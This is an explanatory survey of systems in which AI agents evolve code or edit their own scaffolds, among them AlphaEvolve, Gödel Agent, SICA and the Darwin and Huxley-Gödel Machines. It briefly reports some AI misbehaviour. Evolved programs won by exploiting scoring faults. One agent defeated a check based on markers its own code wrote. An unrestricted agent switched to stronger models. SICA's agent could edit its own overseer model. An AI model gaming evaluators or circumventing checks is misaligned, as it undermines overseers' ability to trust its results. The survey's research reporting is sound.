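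AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result concerns the multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. The saving grows when a program splits large matrices into 4 × 4 blocks and applies the method again at every level. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns have five levels, so the count falls from $49^5$ to $48^5$, a reduction of about 10%. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they either worked only in an arithmetic with two numbers or could not be repeated in this way.

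AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that searches for such methods by gradually adjusting numbers. Over 15 successive edits, it changed how the program chose its starting values, added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, and added a penalty that pushed the entries towards whole or half numbers. The evaluator rounded the entries before checking the result, so an approximate solution couldn't pass as an exact one.

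Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the gains were tiny, such as lowering a bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. AlphaEvolve also arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, all touching a central sphere, which was one more than the previous record. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to present them to it.

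Google also applied AlphaEvolve to its own computing. For its data centres, the system evolved a short formula that ranks the machines that could run a given job. Engineers tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it in all the data centres. It recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle because a machine had run out of memory while its processors were free, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for Google's AI chips. The chip designers confirmed the change was correct, though other design software later found the same simplification independently.

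### Speeding up the training of its own models

One engineering project comes closer to self-improvement because it concerned the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses. Training consists largely of multiplying large matrices. A small, highly optimised program called a kernel does this work by cutting the matrices into tiles. The tiles must fit in the chip's fast memory, but if they are too small, the chip wastes time moving data. The best size also depends on the shape of the matrices, so engineers had written a heuristic, a set of rules for choosing tile sizes.

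AlphaEvolve rewrote that heuristic. The engineers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users and gave half of them to the search. The evaluator timed the kernel on real chips with each proposed heuristic. The engineers used the other half of the shapes to check that the winning heuristic worked on cases it had not been selected for. AlphaEvolve could not change the multiplication itself, so a bad proposal could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong.

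The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures suggest that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time. If so, even eliminating the kernel's running time would have saved no more than that, and further large savings would have to come from other parts of training. Novikov and colleagues report that the automated search took days where engineers would have needed several months, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineers' time as weeks.

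People set the project's direction. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Novikov explained that the team looked for critical pieces where a speedup would have the most impact. The engineers also decided what AlphaEvolve could edit, what counted as success and whether to use the result in training. The headline is misleading if "its own code" means the code that runs AlphaEvolve. The system edited one part of the software that trains Gemini, and the models that wrote the edit did not change.

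Novikov and colleagues nevertheless call this a novel instance of Gemini optimising its own training process. This is fair in that a model's output sped up the training of later models. But the faster kernel performs the same calculation as the old one, so it could improve a later model only if Google used the saved time for more training or research, and a 1% saving would probably make little difference to how well that model writes code. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each round of feedback into the next AlphaEvolve takes months. They suggest a more direct route, training future models on AlphaEvolve's output so that the models can do unaided some of what now takes a long search.

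A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next generation of AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for deciding what data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The post gives no experimental details, so these claims rest on the company's word.

### Successors

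Outside researchers could not inspect AlphaEvolve's code, and several groups built their own versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among them. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which evolves programs in separate populations called islands. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and it outperformed both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine when all three had the same budget. Two newer methods, EvoX and AdaEvolve, also adjust parts of the search while it runs.

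AlphaEvolve became a commercial product. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited preview for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and general release followed in July 2026.

Using such a system still takes human work. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring methods that would steer it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, since writing down a problem is much quicker than finding a version of it that leads the search to useful results. In mathematics, either a computer or a human expert must also be able to confirm that a result is correct, according to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*.

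### A fixed agent that writes other agents

The same method can produce AI agents. In 2024 Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), in which a meta agent writes the scaffolds of new task agents as code. One scaffold might sample several answers from a model and choose the most common. Another might call the model once to solve a problem and again to criticise the solution. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores, writes a new design, corrects it if it fails to run, and tests it on a set of questions. The new design and its score then go into the archive for the next round.

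The meta agent and the task agents it designs are both programs that direct a language model. But a new task agent only answers test questions, and it never takes over the job of designing agents, however well it scores. The meta agent's instructions and model stay fixed, and the archive only gives it more examples to read.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ADAS and ShinkaEvolve on questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The systems chose their best scaffolds using the 2024 questions, and the researchers then tested those scaffolds on the 2025 questions. For comparison, they also had a model write 50 scaffolds independently and picked the best. The scaffolds chosen by all three methods did worse on the 2025 questions than a simple handwritten design that asks the model the same question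 five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The main cause was noise in the scores, which made lucky scaffolds look good. When the researchers tested the scaffolds more carefully, independent sampling produced one about as good as the vote among ten answers.

### Is evolution better than trying again?

An evolutionary system uses compute to build on earlier programs. The simplest alternative is to use that compute to ask the same model for many separate solutions and keep the best. If this works as well, the archive of earlier programs and the rules for choosing which ones to build on contribute little.

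Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that always gave the model the same initial program. This version did markedly worse on matrix multiplication and the touching-spheres problem across the range of computing budgets. The matrix result suggests that this is because, without evolution, the model would have had to make all 15 edits in a single answer.

Gideoni and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They gave each method a budget of $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A second method generated a batch of programs, showed the model a random selection of those that had run successfully, and asked for another batch. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so these counts are not a firm ranking. Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve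 on eight of ten programming-contest problems when each method could write 50 programs.

The second method is a basic form of evolution, because it builds on earlier programs. Unlike ShinkaEvolve, it does not favour programs with higher scores. Its success is therefore stronger evidence against elaborate rules for selecting parents than against reusing earlier work. In ten machine-learning competitions, it beat a purpose-built system called AIDE in six, while independent sampling did at least as well as AIDE in only two.

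Comparisons of this kind depend on how effort is measured. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that researchers usually give each method the same number of attempts. An evolutionary attempt uses more tokens because its prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive. In their 600 runs, each evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a fresh one. With the same number of tokens, sampling therefore gets about six times as many attempts.

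The table shows Oved and colleagues' results for OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. A ratio of 1.05 means evolution's best score was 5% above that of independent sampling. The researchers first removed programs that had won by exploiting scoring faults on two of the tasks, including one that had appeared to beat sampling fivefold.

| Task | Ratio at equal attempts | Ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
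| Placing points so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Sending data between cloud regions cheaply | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Ordering database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of the accounting, but their figures only modestly support this explanation. Accounting for token use lowered the average ratio from 1.09 to 1.07. On four of the five tasks, evolution had only a small lead even before this adjustment, once the faulty programs were removed. The difference between tasks was larger. On the triangle problem, repeatedly improving a good program kept producing gains, whereas on the others a fresh attempt did almost as well.

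Evolution can be defended on several grounds. The comparison covered only about the first fifth of the evolutionary runs, because the independent samples then ran out. Evolution's scores were still rising, while sampling's had mostly levelled off, so a longer comparison might have shown a wider gap. Small leads can also matter a great deal in some fields. AlphaEvolve set a record for packing circles by raising the sum of the radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358, an improvement of less than 0.1%. On the problem of touching spheres, AlphaEvolve reached 593, far above the 438 that both simple methods reached in tests by Gideoni and colleagues, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

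Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger budgets too. They cite later work on formal proofs in which a very simple evolutionary system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at a budget of hundreds of dollars per experiment. They accept that a discovery is valuable whichever search method produced it, but object to treating it as proof that the method was needed.

The prompt and problem statement that people supply can matter more than the choice of search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt contains expert hints about packing circles, and with it the system reached its best published result in all three runs, compared with one of three when the hints were removed. On a problem from mathematical analysis, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search covered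 a wider class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The search programs could not have made that change, because the evaluator determines which functions count as solutions and none of them could edit it.

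## Agents that edit the program they run on

In ADAS, a fixed meta agent designs the task agents, which never take over the design work. Several research groups have removed this division by giving an agent its own source code to improve.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, express the difference as two update rules. Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's method of solving problems after $t$ rounds, $r_t$ its measured score, and $I$ the procedure that improves the method. In a system like ADAS,

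$$\pi_{t+1} = I(\pi_t, r_t)$$

The procedure $I$ has no index because it never changes. In a self-referential system, one that can alter its own means of alteration,

$$\pi_{t+1},\, I_{t+1} = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g)$$

where $g$ is the goal that people have set. The procedure now takes itself as an input and produces its own successor. The equation does not say how much of $I$ can really change. In the systems below, part of it is scaffold code, which the agent can rewrite, and part is a frozen model that decides what to write.

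### Changing code in a running program

Gödel Agent, built by Yin and colleagues, changes its own code while it runs. It is written in Python, which lets a running program read its own functions and replace them, a technique known as monkey patching. A language model chooses among four actions: read the agent's current code, test the current problem solver, replace some of the code, or begin another round of improvement. The main function begins another round by calling itself, because a call already in progress would keep using the old code.

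Gödel Agent relies on scores from a set of practice problems and, despite its name, does not prove anything. Its first problem solver is just a prompt telling the model to reason step by step. On MGSM, a test of mathematics in several languages, that prompt scores 28.0% with GPT-3.5. The rewritten agent reached 64.2% with the same model, compared with 53.4% for ADAS. On three other tests, its lead over ADAS was 1.5 points or less. Yin and colleagues took the ADAS figures from the earlier paper and did not rerun the system.

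Without restrictions, the agent's MGSM score rose to 90.6%, mainly because it began calling stronger models, such as GPT-4o, rather than because it improved the code around the original model. In another experiment, the agent had to combine four numbers to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its use of the language model, it replaced that part of its code with an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle.

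In 92 of 100 trials on MGSM, the self-editing agent's performance dropped temporarily, and in 14 the agent ended up worse than it began. In four, the program stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the module that makes further changes, a danger that a seed AI would also face.

Gödel Agent sometimes changed its improvement procedure for the better, for example by collecting more detailed error reports. But the test scores measure the problem solver, so they don't show whether these changes made later rounds more productive.

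### Letting the best version do the editing

An agent is itself code, so an agent that programs well is a natural choice to improve it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system built on this idea. Like ADAS, SICA keeps an archive of earlier agents and their results. In each round, it has the best agent so far look through the archive, find an improvement and implement it. SICA then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive.

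"Best" takes into account speed and cost as well as accuracy. If $s$ is the share of a benchmark solved, $c$ the cost per problem in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds, the utility is

$$U = 0.5\,s + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

The agent's utility rises by 0.05 if its accuracy increases by ten percentage points, or if it saves two dollars or one minute per problem. If the agent runs out of time, the system halves its utility.

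The starting agent had several tools and sub-agents (agents it could call to do part of a job). It also had an overseer, a model that checked every 30 seconds and could stop an agent that was stuck or off task. The agent could edit all of this, including the overseer.

Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about $7,000. The score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%, but unevenly. It was 47% after round 9, 27% after round 13 and 53% after round 14. A weak version did no lasting damage because the next round went back to the best one. Luck could account for a few points of the rise, but not most of it, since 53% is the highest of 16 measurements on the same 50 problems and a score near 50% on so few problems has a standard error of about seven points.

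Many of the improvements were to the agent's tools. The first version could change a file only by overwriting it, and the agent soon wrote tools that change selected passages. Later it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name.

The method achieved little on reasoning tests. The starting system averaged 76% on a mathematics competition and a set of graduate science questions, although o3-mini, the model in its reasoning sub-agent, scores 87% and 79% on them when working alone at high effort. In many runs the main agent just passed the question to that sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps the agent added to its scaffold interrupted the model's own reasoning.

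### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Unlike SICA, which always builds on its best version, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every version that can still edit code and gives each one a chance to produce the next. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed it at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. The team included Hu, Lu and Clune, who had built ADAS. *Darwin Gödel Machine* appeared in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference.

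The first agent is deliberately simple. It has a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and two tools. One runs commands on the command line. The other can view, create or overwrite a file, but only as a whole, so changing one line means writing out the entire file again. From this agent, the machine grows an archive in repeated cycles:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for some agents than for others.
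2. It takes the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log, the parent's source code, its attempted fix, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. A fixed prompt tells o1 to choose one general improvement and describe it as a feature request.
3. The parent receives the request as a coding job, with its own code as the project to work on. It edits the code, and the edited version is the child.
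4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. The child enters the archive with its score if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

In the main description of the method, the parent agent analyses its own logs and proposes the next feature. In the version that Zhang and colleagues ran, o1 did both because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time, and the parent only implemented the feature that o1 proposed.

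Evaluating agents in stages saves money. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing 80 agents on all 500 tasks in the benchmark would have cost more than $230,000. Only agents that look like the best so far get the full 200-task evaluation, where a more accurate score is worth the extra cost.

### The odds of becoming a parent

Each agent $i$ has a score $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and a number $n_i$ of children that can still edit code. Its weight in the draw is

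$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The first factor rises with the agent's score and equals one half at a score of 50%. The second is a novelty bonus that shrinks as the agent has more working children. An agent's probability of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score cannot be selected.

Suppose the archive holds three agents:

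| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Novelty bonus | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 35.5% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.134 | 47.7% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 16.8% |

B is the most likely parent even though A scores higher, because the system has explored B less. If B produces another working child, B's weight falls to 0.090, below A's. C has about a one-in-six chance despite its low score.

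Zhang and colleagues describe the odds as roughly proportional to the score, but over this range the odds rise much faster. A's score is 2.5 times C's, but with equal numbers of children, A's weight would be more than ten times C's. Because the bonus counts only working children, an agent whose edits always break the program keeps its full bonus however often the system chooses it. Later systems use other rules.

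### Two edits it made to itself

The best agent from the SWE-bench run differs from the first one by six successive edits. One edit let the agent view a chosen range of lines in a file. A later one rebuilt the file-editing tool, removing the command for overwriting a file and adding one that replaces a given piece of text. The new command works only if the text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise it changes nothing and returns an error, so the agent doesn't alter the wrong passage.

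How an agent implemented finer editing seems to have mattered a great deal. Agent 6 in the archive kept the old editing command and added a complicated set of options for changing lines and words. It scored 23.3%, while agent 24, which had the simple replacement command, scored 40.5%. The editing tools may not explain the whole difference, since agent 24 descended from the version that could view selected lines and agent 6 did not.

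The second edit changed how the agent works through a task. The first agent made one attempt and submitted it. An early edit added a check that rejected an attempt if it changed nothing or changed only test files. The later edit had the agent make up to three attempts, each starting from the original code. The agent ran the project's existing tests on every valid attempt and submitted the one with the best result, with a language model helping to choose. The last of the six edits added the earlier attempts and their test results to the prompt for the next attempt.

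An agent uses the same program to fix someone else's code and to edit its own, so when agent 24 became a parent, it changed its own files with the new replacement command. In this machine, unlike in ADAS, the changed part writes the next change.

### What 80 rounds achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the machine for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, on two benchmarks. On their SWE-bench subset, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of mostly single-file programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark score is the better estimate of the agent's performance, because the agent was selected for doing well on those 50 exercises.

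The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money probably went to testing. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, and testing that many on 60 tasks, at $350 per agent, comes to more than $14,000.

Zhang and colleagues ran three altered versions of the method to find out which parts mattered. The first kept the initial agent as the editor throughout, as ADAS would. The second had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. The third kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, which is close to how SICA works.

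| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edit the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edit the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive did the most harm. Without it, the SWE-bench score rose by only three points and the Polyglot score did not rise at all, because one bad edit became the starting point for all later edits.

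The version with a fixed editor matters most for judging self-modification. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, while the full machine gained 30 and 24. An editor that never improved could therefore produce about three-fifths of the total gain, so letting the agents edit themselves accounts for at most 10 to 11 points.

Even that share is uncertain. On SWE-bench, a run without the archive or with a fixed editor cost about $10,000, less than half as much as a run of the full machine, so the versions had equal iterations but unequal spending. A single run can also find a good edit by luck. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full machine on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the fixed-editor version varies as little from run to run, bad luck alone does not explain its 28.0%.

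### Whether the improvements carry over

Zhang and colleagues ran the best agents on different models and compared each with the first agent running on the same model. An agent that had adapted only to its original benchmark or model should lose its advantage on others.

| Benchmark used in the search | Model used in the test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
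| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent transferred well to other models, and it gained even more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model it had evolved with. Zhang and colleagues conclude that improvements on Polyglot transfer too, but a gain of 1.2 or 1.3 points hardly supports this, since it amounts to about three of the benchmark's 225 exercises. The machine had tested its Polyglot agents with o3-mini, and most of the improvements it found seem to have suited that model specifically.

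Transfer between benchmarks shows the same imbalance. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Evolving on Polyglot helped less on SWE-bench, raising the score from the initial agent's 20.0% to 24.5%. In a separate run that used only Python exercises, the best agent did about as well in the other languages as an agent from a run that used all of them.

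Hints about the answers could have inflated the SWE-bench scores, because o1 was given the hidden tests when it wrote its requests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of such hints. The good result on Polyglot is also evidence against this objection, since hints about particular SWE-bench tasks would not have helped there. The SWE-bench test was narrow, since all 200 tasks came from three Python projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy).

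### Where coding agents stand now

In April 2025, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced was OpenHands, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine roughly matched it. Other agents have since scored higher. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists several systems that solve between 70% and 78% of SWE-bench Verified. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites a score of 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks for a later self-editing agent.

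Much of this progress comes from better models. Without any self-editing, the simple agent that Xia and colleagues started from solved 70.6% of the full benchmark with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 20 points lower on a subset of the benchmark.

In Darzi and colleagues' own experiment, changing the model raised scores more than editing the scaffold did. They gave two models the same simple scaffold, which writes a solution, runs the tests and tries once more. On 145 Polyglot exercises that the search for edits had not used, GPT-4o solved 22.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 57.4%, a difference of 35 points. Their best method for choosing edits to the scaffold raised these scores to 28.4% and 65.2%, gains of about six and eight points.

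The proportions depend on the initial scaffold, however. With the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, no more than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the evolved scaffold, it solved three times as many. Poor tools can prevent a model from doing most of what it can do, and self-editing helps most in such cases. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models make some scaffold work unnecessary, but they expect other parts, such as external memory and parallel lines of work, to remain useful because a model cannot take them over.

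### The parts it could not edit

Zhang and colleagues define self-improvement as changing the agent's own code, and they exclude the process around the agent from that definition. Within the agent, the machine could rewrite the prompts, the tools and the order of steps. Several other parts stayed the same from the first iteration to the last:

- **The models.** The machine did not retrain Claude, o3-mini or o1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its training script and produce a new model, but they left this out because of the computing cost and the added complexity.
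- **The archive rules.** People decided that an agent must be able to edit code to enter the archive.
- **Parent selection.** The formula and its two constants, 10 and 0.5, did not change.
- **The evaluator.** The agents could not choose the benchmark tasks, the tests or the thresholds between stages. In a side experiment, though, one agent defeated a check that depended on markers written by its own code.
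- **The route from logs to instructions.** The same model, o1, read every log with the same prompt.

The last of these is important because it determines which ideas the parents receive. People also wrote a good deal of guidance into the prompt, including an explanation of how the agent's code is organised and advice to make tools that work on any project, avoid loops that might never end, and not force the model to use a particular tool. No agent can correct the prompt if this advice is wrong or a kind of improvement is missing. A later system, Hyperagents, makes part of this procedure editable.

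Zhang and colleagues kept the search process fixed mainly because of their budget. The process is ordinary code, which a coding agent could edit in principle. But testing whether a new selection rule is better requires running it for many iterations to see what agents it produces. At $22,000 a run, even a few such comparisons would be expensive.

### Does better coding mean better self-editing?

The Darwin Gödel Machine measures how many programming tasks an agent solves, not how good it is at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that a higher score means a better ability to self-modify. Sakana AI's announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, goes further and presents this as something the results show.

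The argument for the assumption is that editing an agent's code is a programming job, so a better programmer should do it better. The experiments offer some support. In the full machine, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent did all the editing. The better agents seem to have broken their own programs less often. But a new agent that can still edit code is not necessarily better than the agent that made it.

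The objection is that improving an agent requires a good idea of what to change, as well as the skill to make the change. SWE-bench tasks come with a description of the problem, and so do the requests from o1. A high score therefore indicates that an agent can carry out a request, but is little evidence that it could have thought of one. As long as o1 supplies the ideas, an agent's progress can improve only how well they are carried out.

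Some edits may also help more with the benchmark than with self-editing. For example, making three attempts and keeping the one that passes the most tests works well when a project has tests for the relevant behaviour. An agent's own code can have tests for whether a tool works, but there is no quick test for whether a change has made the agent a better programmer, so finding out requires running the benchmark.

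The fixed-editor comparison also leaves open whether the agents kept getting better at editing. Its editor was the weakest agent, the one that had to overwrite whole files. The full machine may have done better because its agents kept improving as editors, or only because it soon had an editor with decent tools. A run in which a strong agent does all the editing from the start would help separate these explanations. A more direct test would give an early agent and a late one the same requests and the same code to edit many times, and compare the average scores of their children.

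Some evidence suggests that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to whether it is worth building on. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report a mismatch between agents' benchmark performance and their potential for self-improvement, or metaproductivity. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results also suggest this. Two agents on the path to its best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. The version that always built on the highest-scoring agent finished about ten points behind the full machine, though part of that gap may exist because a search that keeps returning to one agent tries fewer different ideas.

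## Choosing which version to build on

The best-scoring version can be a poor parent. Suppose one version of the bug-fixing agent gains a few points from a long list of rules for common bugs. Adding more rules would help little, and every later edit has to work around the existing ones. Another version has a better file-editing tool but scores badly because of a fault in the step that runs the tests. Fixing that fault could produce a child that outscores every other version in the archive. Scores from a handful of tasks also depend a lot on luck, so the top scorer may not be the best at solving tasks.

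The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses each parent by its own score and its number of working children, but not by how well those children perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses each parent by the results of its whole lineage.

### Scoring a version by its descendants

Wang and colleagues, a team that includes Schmidhuber, named the machine after the biologist Julian Huxley. They borrowed his idea of a clade, which is a common ancestor together with all its descendants. Their measure of an agent $a$ is its clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. If the search ends by picking the agent with the best true score, this is

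$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $C(a)$ is the lineage of $a$ when the search ends, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves. CMP is therefore the expected score of the best agent in that lineage.

Nobody can compute this during the search, because it depends on agents that do not exist yet. The machine estimates it by pooling all the tests that the agent and its descendants have taken so far:

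$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n_s^C(a)}{n_s^C(a) + n_f^C(a)}$$

where $n_s^C$ and $n_f^C$ are the lineage's total successes and failures. This is an average rather than a maximum. But the machine gives more tests to agents that do well, so the stronger descendants count for more in the pool.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that every self-edit uses one unit of the budget, and that finding proofs uses none. Under these assumptions, CMP is the expected result of building on a given agent, and the ideal machine builds on the agent with the higher CMP. The theorem shows why a perfect estimate of CMP would be useful, but it does not show that the pooled pass rate is close to a perfect estimate. It also leaves out the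 computation needed to find proofs, a major obstacle to building the original machine.

### Does a high score predict good descendants?

To find out, Wang and colleagues examined the finished archives of SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and their own system. For each agent, they took the score of its best descendant and compared it with the estimate that the search method had used. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on the agent's own score, which had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.44 with the score of the best descendant. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relation.)

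The lineage estimate did better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more tests counted for more. The researchers excluded each agent's own tests and the branch containing its best descendant from this estimate, so the correlation measures how well the agent's other branches predict its best one. When every agent counted equally, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.87, so the advantage over SICA's 0.44 on SWE-bench was small.

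These results support the claim that an agent's own score is a weak guide, but they are probably biased towards any method that favours the agents it rates highly. Those agents get more children, and so more chances of a high-scoring one, even if the rating is meaningless. CMP also measures how good the descendants are, not how much they improved, so a lineage can rate well because its founder was already strong and passed on its code, without being any better at editing.

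### Drawing the next parent

A pass rate based on ten tests is less certain than one based on a hundred. The machine accounts for this with Beta distributions, which spread probability over the numbers from 0 to 1 and here describe what an agent's true pass rate might be. To choose a parent, it draws one random number for each agent from

$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s^C),\; \kappa(1+n_f^C)\big)$$

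and selects the agent with the highest draw. This method is called Thompson sampling. An agent with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high number and gets a chance. As tests accumulate, the distribution narrows around the measured pass rate.

The mean of a $\mathrm{Beta}(x, y)$ distribution is $x/(x+y)$. In an invented example with two agents and a concentration $\kappa$ of 1, version A solves 3 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 45 of 60. Version B solves 6 of 10 and its descendants solve 20 of 60.

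| Version | Own results | Mean | Lineage results | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 10, Beta(4, 8) | 0.33 | 48 of 70, Beta(49, 23) | 0.68 |
| B | 6 of 10, Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 | 26 of 70, Beta(27, 45) | 0.38 |

B would win about nine draws in ten if the two were judged on their own results, but A would win almost every time if they were judged on the results of their lineages. In a real archive, A's descendants would also be in the draw, and the best of them would often beat A. The rule therefore tends to direct effort to a productive lineage rather than to one particular ancestor.

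The concentration equals the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and reaches 4 when a quarter of the budget remains, which roughly halves the spread of each distribution. So the search explores widely at first and later focuses on the agents with the best record.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives every working child a fixed batch of tests, even if it fails the early ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time and chooses which agent to test by a similar draw from each agent's own results. It creates a new agent only when the archive holds no more than $N^{0.6}$ agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. This allows about 24 agents after 200 tests and about 55 after 800. To select the final agent, it compares a chosen percentile of each agent's distribution rather than the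 raw pass rate, so an agent with a perfect record on only four tasks does not automatically win.

### What the Huxley-Gödel Machine achieved

In the main comparison, all three methods started from the same agent, used the same models and had a limit of 800 tests. The Polyglot runs used a subset of the benchmark.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
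| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Not completed | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests because its prompts became too long for the model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved about two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark, a difference that could easily be chance. Its saving in computing time is much larger, but the lineage rule may not be the main reason. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents in smaller steps and runs many edits and tests at once, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these changes.

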